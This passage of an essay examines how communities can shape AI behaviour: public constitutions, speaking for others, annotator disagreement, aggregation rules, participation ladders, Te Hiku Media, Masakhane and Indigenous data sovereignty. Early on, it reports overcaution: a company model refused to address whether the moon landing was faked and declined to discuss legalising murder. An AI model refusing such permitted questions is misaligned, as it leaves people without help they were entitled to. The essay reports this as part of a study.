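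The clearest difference was on BBQ, the test for stereotypes, where the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including disability. The improvement on disability fits the principle about accessibility, but the experiment cannot establish that this principle caused it, because the constitutions also differed in wording and in how often they repeated ideas. The researchers could have separated the public's ideas from their wording by rewriting Anthropic's principles in the same positive style and training a third model on them.

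Their examples suggest that the public's model engaged more readily with questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, it argued against the idea, while the company's model declined to discuss it. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common those differences were.

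Huang and colleagues also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people across the political spectrum. The model trained on the public's principles matched every political group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to take sides, as the participants had asked. People may want a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions. But a developer who measured alignment by closeness to a country's survey answers, as studies based on the Inglehart-Welzel map do, would have concluded that consulting Americans had made the model slightly less aligned with them.

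Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted a year later that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. There is therefore fairly good evidence that public input changed behaviour, but mostly indirect evidence that it produced the behaviour participants wanted. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining the public's wishes with expert knowledge, which would bring training on public input closer to Samiksha's mixture of organisations and ordinary users.

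The experiment also concerned a national public rather than a community in the narrower sense. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a step toward more democratic alignment but notes that it involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement protects a large minority whose members vote alike, but does little for a small one. Suppose a community makes up 4% of each group and all its members reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92, so the statement easily enters the constitution. If the same community proposes a rule about naming the dead, and most other participants have no opinion and vote "pass", the rule stays out.

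## Who speaks for a community that disagrees

A developer can keep a national majority from outvoting a small community by consulting the community separately, but the community will have its own majorities and minorities. Some members may want a chatbot to leave out the names of the recently dead for a year, others for a month, and a few may not mind the names at all. A spokesperson can give only some members' view, and the rest may find her criteria as foreign as those of a developer in California. This objection weakens the argument from authority more than the argument from meaning, since insiders can understand one another perfectly and still want different things.

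### Speaking for other people

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether anyone can validly speak for people who are unlike them or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person stories about Native women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed. According to an editor's note to Dark Matter's *Nobody Home* (1990), Lee Maracle, one of those writers, said that Native authors had little space and would have none if Cameron took it. This complaint would hold even if the stories were completely accurate. An outsider's rubric could do similar harm, because a developer who already has a usable rubric has little reason to pay a community to write another.

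Alcoff's second example is President George H. W. Bush. After Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's elections in 1989, Bush declared that the voice of the Panamanian people had spoken, and then planned an invasion. He may have been right about how Panamanians voted, but a vote against Noriega's candidate was not a request for an invasion. A community's own spokesperson can also add to what people told her. If members say they want their recordings kept private, she might report that they want every request to go through her organisation.

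Some feminists concluded that people should speak only for themselves. The philosopher Joyce Trebilcot resolved not to try to replace other women's beliefs with her own, because she thought doing so was a kind of coercion. Alcoff rejected speaking only for oneself as a general solution, since staying silent also affects other people and can leave the speaking to someone worse. A developer who declined on principle to write criteria for other communities would likewise leave them with the chatbot's defaults.

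Alcoff instead wanted would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, whom they answer to, and what their words will probably do to the people concerned. These are good questions, but speakers ask them of themselves. A company could discuss all four internally, decide that its motives were sound, and release its rubric unchanged.

The questions also apply to insiders. Voters authorise elected representatives and can later remove them, but most people who speak for communities hold no office. Salkin, in *Democracy within, justice without*, calls this informal representation a potential lifeline for oppressed groups, but takes seriously the objection that such representatives are unauthorised and unaccountable. Salkin points out that an audience can make someone a spokesperson by treating them as one, without the group's authorisation or any intention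 on the speaker's part. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others keep treating as a group's voice even when they object.

Suppose a developer invites a deaf engineer to a meeting and writes down her preferences as those of Deaf people in Britain. The engineer has become a spokesperson, even if she said she spoke only for herself. Johnson and colleagues tried to avoid this in their workshops on canes and sarees by treating participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives. But they also called the results "community-informed" rubrics, and a developer who downloads one could easily take it for the community's view.

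The people developers manage to consult are also seldom typical of their communities. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls a journalist who offered to give him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. He is Black, but he was also a tenure-track professor, and he worried the offer was a trap. Community members who can join an online workshop in English may be just as unusual.

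### Minorities within minorities

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) that people who defend special rights for minority cultures pay too little attention to inequality within those cultures. Philosophers call this the problem of minorities within minorities, although Okin's main example was women, who are about half of most groups.

Defenders of group rights such as Will Kymlicka argued that people need a secure culture to develop self-respect and choose how to live. Okin replied that a person's place within her culture matters at least as much as whether the culture survives. Many customs concern marriage, children and the home, so a decision to protect them affects women more than men. Domestic work also limits who can take part in public life, where communities make such decisions. Much of the control over women happens inside families,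 so outsiders who look only at formal rules will miss it.

Okin cited Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant students at a high school in urban California. The young men tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while the young women felt they had to find a way between them and suffered considerably in doing so. Okin concluded that women must be fully represented when a group negotiates its rights, and that young women in particular must be included because older women often help enforce the group's rules.

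One of the Indian organisations that advised the Samiksha researchers wanted a chatbot to take account of the family's position when a woman's relatives opposed her taking a training course. On Okin's view, the developer should ask women in that situation what they want, without their relatives present.

In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh agreed with much of this but thought "woman" was too broad a category. In some societies, women have low status when young and great authority when old, so it is hard to say how unequal they are over a lifetime. He described Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. He argued that calling such girls indoctrinated denies them the equality that feminists are defending.

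In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, Bhabha welcomed Okin's attention to conflicts within minorities but suggested that her appeal to younger women resembled "divide and rule". In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin answered that she wanted to hear the feminists already inside these cultures. She still called for independent discussions with the women of any culture whose spokesmen claim group rights, and acknowledged that young women disagreed about headscarves.

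Okin's reply has a weakness, though. She wrote that Orthodox Jewish women who believed their religion gave them equal dignity with men would be "seriously deluded". A developer who consults women but discounts those who defend the custom has decided the result in advance. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, calls this a genuine dilemma. He accepts that elites usually dominate groups and that people often go along with customs because of how they grew up. But setting aside people's preferences for that reason also leaves them without a voice. Okin's case for separate meetings still holds, provided that the developer also records what the custom's defenders say.

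### What an annotator's judgement is for

Once a developer has found people to ask, she has to decide what to do when their answers differ. Most chatbots learn partly from annotators, people who compare possible answers so that training can make the preferred kind more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that an annotator's judgement can play three different roles, and that developers rarely say which they have in mind. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

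An annotator may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences. When they chose annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff. An annotator in this role who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and they can overrule her.

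Her judgement may instead be evidence. If it is evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, disagreement means somebody is wrong, and a vote can help find out who. Suppose each annotator is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority vote among three annotators will be right about 65% of the time, and among eleven about 75%. The advantage disappears if all eleven learned the same mistake from the same website.

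An annotator can also supply evidence about what her community thinks, including how much its members disagree. If six out of ten members find a word offensive, the developer should record 60%, because recording only "offensive" would lose what the annotator learned about the other four.

In the third role, annotators have the authority to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if she disagrees. They don't have to agree or be right, but they need a fair way to settle their differences. Majority rule is the usual choice, partly because people who lose one vote can hope to win others.

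Coyne recommends handling different kinds of question separately, and a single obituary can raise several. The date of the painter's death is a fact that members can look up, and a survey can measure how many of them find it painful to see his name. If half of them do, they still have to decide what the chatbot should do.

Coyne's account of authority fits a national public better than it fits many communities. He thinks annotators get their authority from being a random or representative group and from the designers' consent, and he doubts that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. The advisory board at Kahnawake was not a random sample, but it had a better claim to decide than ten residents chosen at random. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites Coyne's authority model to justify relying on a single community lead.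 That lead's authority would have to come from consulting members beforehand.

### Ten members and three criteria

Suppose ten members of a community consider how a chatbot should answer questions about people who have recently died. All ten want a warning before any photograph. Six want the chatbot to leave out the person's name. The other four don't mind names, but it matters a great deal to them that the chatbot never mentions the cause of death. The criteria that survive depend on the rule for combining the members' views:

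| Rule | Warning before photographs (10 of 10) | No name (6 of 10) | No cause of death (4 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop contested criteria | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Majority rule | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Protect a minority's essential criteria | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Johnson and colleagues came close to the first rule by building their rubrics from features that participants agreed on. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of alignment datasets also filter out examples on which annotators disagree. For their public constitution, Anthropic's researchers multiplied two groups' rates of agreement, which would have the same effect here. If the six and the four are the two groups, the warning scores 1 × 1 = 1 and every other criterion scores 1 × 0 = 0.

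Dropping contested criteria leaves the decision to the chatbot's developer, an outsider, even though it looks neutral. With no criterion for names or causes of death, the chatbot will do whatever it was trained to do, which probably means printing both. All ten members wanted it to leave something out, but because they disagreed about what, the developer's default applies to both questions.

Majority rule at least gives the decision to members. Social Chemistry 101 did something similar by training models on the most common moral judgements. The rule works much better when the majority changes from one question to the next. Suppose ten members vote on twenty criteria for a rubric, and each vote splits six to four. If the splits fall at random, each member can expect to win about twelve votes. If the same six always vote together, the other four lose all twenty and have little reason to regard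 the rubric as theirs.

For the third rule, the nearest real example that Coyne discusses is a training method that Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024, which gives priority to the groups a model serves worst. Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the cause of death, the six are satisfied to a degree of 0.9 and the four to a degree of 0.3. When it leaves the cause out, the figures are 0.6 and 0.7. The average over all ten members is

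0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 with the cause of death, and

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64 without it.

A developer who maximises the average will therefore mention the cause, but one who looks at the worst-served group will compare 0.3 with 0.6 and leave it out.

This method can protect only groups that the developer has already identified. If she has labelled everyone by village, and the four are young women from several villages, she will not notice that the chatbot serves them badly. Somebody also has to decide which criteria are essential, and members have an incentive to say that all of theirs are, though the community could limit each member to one or two. No rule can keep all the criteria if they conflict, as they would if the four insisted that the name appear. The chatbot would then have to treat families differently, and it seldom knows which family it is dealing with.

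In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each annotator would judge an example. The developer then decides how much weight each group gets by choosing a jury, for instance six members from one group and four from another. This makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but still leaves it to the developer.

### How much members disagree

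These rules would matter less if members of a community mostly agreed with one another and disagreed mainly with outsiders. Surveys of values suggest that this is not true of nations, at least. By Hofstede's figure, nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variation, and the other 95.8% is between people of the same country. If the total variance is 1, the average squared difference between two people from the same country is 2 × 0.958 ≈ 1.92, compared with 2.00 for two people drawn from the whole sample regardless of country.

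Some of the variation within countries is noise, such as misread questions and passing moods. Even if half of it were noise, nationality would explain only 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.479) ≈ 8% of the remaining variation.

Nations are also much larger and more varied than most communities, and people may agree more on settled customs than on general values. People at the same mosque may differ widely about ambition or trust in strangers while nearly all agree that shoes come off at the door. Community members probably agree less about how a chatbot should behave, because they have no long-standing custom to follow. Even with familiar objects such as canes and drums, workshop participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures.

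An early resource on disagreement about chatbots was PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It links ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 people from 75 countries to profiles of the raters, so researchers can compare disagreement within countries with disagreement between them. But Kirk and colleagues sought out controversial topics, so PRISM is a poor guide to how much people disagree about everyday requests. Comparable figures for small communities are scarce.

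Some measured disagreement may not reflect different values. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that the annotators could not tell whether to apply company policy, their community's standards or their own. Two annotators who agree about what the company wants and what their neighbours want might still give different answers, because one is applying company policy and the other community standards. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A developer should therefore check that community members were answering the same question before concluding that the community is divided.

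A chatbot that recognised disagreement could sometimes describe it or ask the user for more information, instead of taking one side. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, legitimate disagreement or missing information. They judged that 13.7% of the 364 replies handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% if partial successes counted. They call the study a pilot that shows a gap in ordinary testing, and its overall figures combine disagreement with the other two problems. Still, a developer who lets the chatbot decide how to handle contested questions can expect it to pick a side fairly often.

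### Whether disagreement favours outsiders

An outside developer faces the same choice between the six and the four as an insider would, and she knows less about why they differ. She may not know that the four all lost relatives in the same accident, or that the six include everyone on the village council. This weakens one possible defense of outside frameworks, that the developer may as well decide if no insider can speak for everyone.

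Kukathas makes a related argument about the state. If elites can take control of a small group, they are also better placed than its weaker members to influence any higher power meant to correct the imbalance. To show what a confident higher power can do, he cites Australia, where mostly well-intentioned officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families. The officials believed the children would benefit from growing up in white foster homes, but they caused great suffering to both children and parents. Writing a rubric is a far smaller intervention, but an AI company that overrules a community's leaders on behalf of weaker members also relies on its own idea of what those members need, unless it has asked them.

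An outsider does have one advantage in belonging to none of the community's factions. Two families who distrust each other may both be willing to talk to her, and young women may tell her things they wouldn't say in front of an aunt. This is a good reason to have outsiders run meetings and keep records, but it does not give them a better claim to decide between the sides when a community splits six to four.

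The objection better supports procedures that members can contest. Under the Kahnawake partners' procedure for publications, anyone who disagreed with an interpretation could have their own printed beside it. A community's rubric could similarly show how many members supported each criterion, include the minority's reasons, and explain how to reopen the question. A developer who saw the votes of ten, six and four would know that leaving out names was a majority view, which a plain list of criteria would not show.

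Contesting a rubric takes time and some courage, so the members who most need to object may be the least likely to. In a group of ten, even an anonymous vote of six to four may reveal who voted which way. Kukathas relies on a different safeguard, the freedom to leave. A member who dislikes her community's chatbot can use another one, which is much easier than leaving her family. But switching does not stop everyone else from seeing the pictures of people like her that the community's filter has approved.

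Members could also vote on which of the three rules to use, but they would need a rule for counting that vote. Every procedure therefore begins with a rule that nobody has voted on, and often the developer or the community's existing leaders choose it. Their choice is easier to justify if the four can later get the rule changed. The four cannot do that if a change requires a majority and the same six always vote together.

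## Whether participation gives communities control over AI systems

A community can agree on a fair way to change its rubric and still be unable to make a developer use the rubric. The argument from authority requires members to decide what an AI system does, but in many projects called participatory they decide very little. Whether participation gives members control depends on which decisions they make and who can overrule them.

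### The sceptics' case

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. She drew her examples from federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, where officials often invited residents to meetings and then carried out plans they had already made. Her ladder has eight rungs, and the table shows what each rung might look like if a developer were writing criteria for obituaries.

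| Rung | Arnstein's category | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Appoint members to a committee that exists to endorse its plan |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Hold sessions to cure members of their distrust of chatbots |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Tell members what the chatbot will do |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Survey members, then decide alone |
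| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Give a few members seats on a panel it can outvote |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Agree criteria that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Leave the final decision on the criteria to members |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Hand the chatbot over to the community to run |

Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes her point that such participation lets the powerful claim to have considered every side. A developer that surveys a community and ignores the answers can still say it consulted people, which may make its criteria harder to challenge than if it had asked nobody.

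Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification. It also makes it easy to place a whole project on one rung, although a community may have the final say on only some of the project's decisions. At Kahnawake, the advisory board could stop a proposal that the researchers supported, but no partner could veto a publication.

The development scholars Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari extended the criticism to foreign aid in *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, a 2001 collection they edited. By then, many aid agencies expected projects to involve the people they were meant to help. Cooke and Kothari asked whether facilitators were overriding existing, legitimate ways of making decisions, whether group discussions strengthened people who were already powerful, and whether participatory methods had displaced methods that would work better. In one chapter, the anthropologist David Mosse described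 a farming project he had worked on in western India. Villagers learned what the project could provide and asked for that, and the project then treated their requests as local needs. Community members who meet with a chatbot company may likewise ask for a better chatbot because the company has nothing else to offer.

Birhane and colleagues give an older example from British colonial Africa, where officials in the 1920s governed through local chiefs. Africans took part in government, but their participation helped make colonial rule look legitimate.

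Mona Sloane and colleagues applied this kind of criticism to AI. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) summarises their distinction between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People whose data a company uses without consent or payment are doing work. A one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether to build a system as well as how. Critics call it "participation-washing" when a project presents work or brief consultation as shared power.

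These arguments show that communities can participate without changing who holds power. Finding out how often this happens in AI requires surveys of actual projects.

### How much participants have decided

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them.

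| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Contribute to the design of the model | 8 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Others wanted to offer more but said that deadlines, short-term funding and company targets prevented them.

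The zero in the table is weak evidence that participants never persuade teams not to use AI. A team that had been persuaded would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, so the method could hardly have found such a case. The other figures are better evidence, although they describe research from 2023 and earlier.

*Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a later review by Magana Arango and Shilton, covers a wider range of organisations. It examines which parts of AI development were shared with participants in 95 projects by governments, charities, companies and universities. WeBuildAI, which developed an algorithm to match donated food with the organisations that needed it, was among the projects that shared the most. Participants assigned scores that determined how much weight the algorithm gave each factor. They later saw visualisations of the resulting models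 and chose the one that best expressed their beliefs. This gave them a direct say in the trade-off between fairness and efficiency, which an interview about the app's layout would not have done.

Only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in enough detail for Magana Arango and Shilton to match them to stages of development. For the other 38, an outsider would struggle to tell what participants had decided. Some evidence also disappeared during the review, such as Colombia's website on AI policy, which went offline after a new government took office.

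*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) combined these 95 projects with others into an atlas of 131 and classified 39 of them as community-led. Participants were involved in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57. They were involved in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9.

Participants appear much more influential over a system's purpose in the atlas than in Delgado and colleagues' review. This is probably partly because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excludes ordinary user testing. People can also help formulate a problem without having the final say about it. The two reviews' findings are closer for the model itself, which participants helped design in 10% of the earlier projects and train in 12% of the later ones. Both collections are incomplete and probably miss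 local projects that nobody described in English.

People can work on a model without controlling it. Patients who can make a clinic withdraw a chatbot have more control over it than volunteers who label ten thousand examples for its training.

### When labelling data counts as participation

Annotation is the most common way for people outside a company to affect a model, but whether it counts as participation is disputed. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million labelled pictures used to train and test image recognition. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the pictures. Their judgements affected a generation of AI systems, but the researchers who built ImageNet had already chosen the categories, and the workers had no say in how the results were used.

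*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) counts annotation as participation when someone can document its influence and link it to a change in the system or its governance. This test is useful for identifying influence but poor for identifying control, because a company could keep full records of how each worker's labels changed its model and still refuse to let workers question the categories. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes annotation workshops designed around collaboration and care. Such workshops may treat annotators better, but annotators gain control only if their decisions bind whoever uses the data. Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, in *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects*, more usefully distinguish participation in labour from participation in governance.

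If a company pays a community member to mark an AI system's replies about dead people as "acceptable" or "offensive", she is supplying labour. If she can add the label "names the person too soon", she also helps to define the criteria. She and her neighbours have control only if they can withhold their labels when they object to the company's plans, which requires them to own the labels.

### Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings

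Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known case of a community organisation that kept its data and built its own system. It wanted to transcribe decades of radio recordings, including many of elders who had grown up speaking Māori, so that people could search them. A speech recogniser could do in less time what would have taken years by hand, but to train one, Te Hiku first needed many hours of speech matched to written text.

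In 2018, Te Hiku Media asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud on a website and encouraged community groups to compete over who could record the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 phrases, or more than 300 hours of speech. People had reason to trust the request because it came from a broadcaster they knew and was meant to preserve their own language.

The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2022 that Te Hiku's first speech recogniser transcribed Māori with 86% accuracy. By 2024, the chip company Nvidia, whose hardware and software Te Hiku was using, was reporting 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixed Māori and English. The lower accuracy on mixed speech matters because many speakers switch between the two languages in ordinary conversation.

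Te Hiku did not release the recordings as open data. It argued that large companies were far better able to exploit open data than Māori were, and could sell the resulting products back to Māori. It also turned down Lionbridge, an American company that wanted to pay for Māori speech. Instead, Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data, not its owner. Anyone who uses the data must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori.

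The licence binds only those who get the data from Te Hiku. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio from the internet. Its paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its campaign. Te Hiku's staff described Whisper as a case study in colonisation and asked what right OpenAI had to the recordings. The true amount of Māori may have been much smaller, since OpenAI's researchers found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh in the same collection was English. Either way, Te Hiku's refusal to sell did not stop OpenAI from building a product that it said could handle Māori.

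Te Hiku has since used its work for other tools, including an app for practising pronunciation. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a model of speech technology made by and for Māori. Te Hiku has far more control than the participants in most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, because it chose the task, holds the recordings and decides who may use them. But it also had engineers, an archive and, from 2019, a seven-year government grant of NZ$13 million. Few communities have any of these, and even Te Hiku depended on American chips.

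### Masakhane and African-language translation

Masakhane, a network of African researchers whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, shared control in a different way. It began in 2019, when translation software served few African languages well. Its organisers published a notebook of code that anyone could run on free online computers. A participant picked a language, found texts in both that language and English, trained a translation model with the notebook and shared the results. Others helped when something went wrong, and for some languages, speakers judged the translations.

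In a 2020 paper on participatory research, members of Masakhane reported results for more than 30 languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. Some contributors had no formal training in machine learning. They chose the languages and trained the models themselves, which participants in other projects have rarely been able to do.

Masakhane, a network of Africans who built translation models, had less control over the data than over the models. Many of its early models were trained on JW300, a large collection of texts that Jehovah's Witnesses had translated into hundreds of languages. Because the texts were religious, a model trained on them may translate a sermon better than a news report. The legal scholar Chijioke Okorie and the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate recounted in 2024 that Masakhane had asked for permission to use the material and been refused. The site that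 hosted the collection later removed it. A religious organisation based in the United States could thus take away the network's main source of text.

Masakhane's members then made more data of their own. A 2022 paper describes their news translations for 16 African languages, which they used to adapt large models released by companies including Google and Meta. A few thousand good translations were often enough to improve the results considerably. This suggests that small communities can change a large model's behaviour without collecting the vast amounts of text needed to build one. But Masakhane has published many of its datasets and models, so it has less say than Te Hiku over what others do with them. Openness helped researchers who could not have collected the data themselves, and a licence as strict as Te Hiku's might have excluded some of them.

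### What OCAP and CARE can enforce

Indigenous organisations have written general principles for cases like these. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP in the late 1990s while running their own health survey. The letters stand for:

- **Ownership:** a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns her personal information.
- **Control:** it has a say at every stage of research about it, from the plan to the use of the results.
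- **Access:** it can see data about itself, whoever holds them.
- **Possession:** it physically holds the data, which makes its ownership easier to protect.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles were a response to the earlier FAIR principles, which were meant to make scientific data easy to find and reuse but did not address who would gain from the reuse.

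OCAP and CARE have legal force mainly when someone writes them into a contract, a licence or the rules of a funder or ethics board, because neither is a law. Suppose a university signs an agreement with a First Nation to use recordings only for teaching, then gives them to an AI company. The Nation can sue the university for breaking the agreement and refuse to work with it again, but it may have no claim under that agreement against the company, which never signed it.

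A community that holds its own data can control access to it without having to win a lawsuit. If the recordings are on the Nation's own server, the company has to ask before it can get them from there. The Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, did not have that control over the blood that members gave to Arizona State University researchers from 1990. Members understood that the blood was for a study of diabetes, but researchers also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. In 2010, after a long legal fight, the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining blood, but the tribe could not take back the published findings. An AI company would have similar trouble removing what a model had already learned from a recording, unless it trained the model again without that recording.

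The principles therefore give a community the most control before it hands over its data, and the least when the data are already public. They also barely cover the criteria for how an AI system should behave. A Nation that possesses every recording of its language can stop a company from using them, but possessing the recordings does not let it decide how a general chatbot answers questions about members who have recently died.

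### Why general-purpose models are harder to control

Te Hiku and Masakhane each built systems for a known task and known users, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know who will use it or for what. Suresh and colleagues argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model intended for nearly everyone. Participants cannot easily discuss harms when nobody knows how the model will be used, and the few companies that can afford to build such models are not accountable to any particular community.

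Suresh and colleagues looked at how developers already used public input. They classed ordinary training on human ratings as consultation, because annotators usually just compare outputs to serve goals the developer has set. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution gave people more room to propose ideas, but the researchers considered the stakes low. Participants could not decide whether Anthropic built the model or what other data it learned from, and nothing guaranteed that their principles would affect the model's behaviour.

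Their remedy is to move most participation away from the general model, which they call the "foundation", to two layers above it. The first is a "subfloor" for a particular field, such as reproductive health, where the people concerned develop shared data, tools and rules. The second is the "surface", where a community shapes one use, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions about fertility. Many applications can use work done on the subfloor, so each clinic doesn't have to start again.

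Bereavement services and Aboriginal media organisations might agree on a subfloor rule for obituaries that requires a chatbot to check whether a family restricts the use of a name. At the surface, one community's funeral service could decide how long the restriction lasts and who can lift it. This would probably give members more say than voting in a national poll, because they would be deciding about a service they knew.

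A Montreal project described in the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) shows what community criteria can do at roughly this level. Thirty community organisations helped develop criteria for pictures of inclusive public spaces. Over two years, the project reduced 634 concepts from the communities to six criteria and collected 37,710 comparisons between pictures. Mushkani used the comparisons to adjust an existing image model. When residents later compared its pictures with the original model's, they preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but were neutral in 1,100, more than half of the total. Mushkani treats these neutral answers as a reason for more discussion rather than as noise.

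In the layered approach, the upper layers still depend on the foundation. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the original's faults, including its biases. A developer can also change or withdraw a model that a community's service relies on. The community could avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, but that would not resolve an objection to how the developer got the training data.

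A more serious gap is that many people use general chatbots directly. If someone asks one about a painter who died last week, the funeral service's chatbot isn't involved, so the community's rules about names have no effect. The proposal works only for uses that somebody has built a service for, and the foundation model's developer remains in charge of the rest.

### What large developers have done with public input

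*Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on an OECD policy site, says that every major AI lab now conducts some form of public consultation. OpenAI described one in some detail in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible replies from its models, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to make other changes.

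This is better than a survey whose results a company never publishes, because outsiders could see some of what changed. It is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since OpenAI wrote the original document, chose the questions and decided which objections to accept. A sample of about 1,000 people from many countries also cannot represent small communities. If it matched the world's population, it would include on average one person from a people of eight million, and probably nobody from Kahnawake.

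Anthropic relied more on specialists for the long constitution it published in January 2026. Its staff wrote the document and asked outside experts for comments. Experts may find faults that a public poll would miss, but they have no authority to speak for a community unless it gave them that authority. Neither exercise gave anyone outside the company the power to block a rule or delay a model.

Companies have some reason to keep these decisions, since they are legally responsible for their products and a rule that one group wants may harm another. Still, *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause "participation fatigue", in which people stop taking part. Better-run polls would not correct the imbalance, which Bao and colleagues trace to the concentration of computing power, data and institutional authority. This concentration lets a few organisations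 shape the preferences that models learn.

### The 2026 debate over African and Māori AI

Such concentration is one reason African and Indigenous technologists increasingly argue about sovereignty over AI as a whole, not just over data. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Nigatu (2026) reports on a workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers, where participants thought sovereignty also had to cover computers, storage, funding, policy and a share of the profits. Nigatu calls it "borderline theatrical" to add African languages to a large dataset and regard this as meaningful inclusion.

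The participants disagreed on how to achieve this. Some pointed to the rapid progress of China and India, and some wanted African investors to replace Western ones. Others preferred slower development led by communities, and panellists warned that fast growth in Asia had harmed people and the environment. The dispute matters for control because an African company with African investors, based in Nairobi or Lagos, would be closer to rural users than one in California, but might still set criteria for them without asking them.

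Māori technologists have made similar arguments. *Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Dan Te Whenua Walker wants Māori to help shape AI, not just consume it. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Amber Craig compares the taking of Māori data to the surveying and taking of Māori land. Like Te Hiku before her, Craig fears that companies will take Māori knowledge overseas and sell it back to Māori. Her community at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host that data on its own land.

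In the United States, Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute uses "Tribal digital sovereignty" to mean a Nation governing its own data, models, code, contracts and data centres. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports that she presented the idea to investors, who can press companies in ways a small Nation often cannot. It also notes that the country's 575 federally recognised tribes may each take a different approach to AI.

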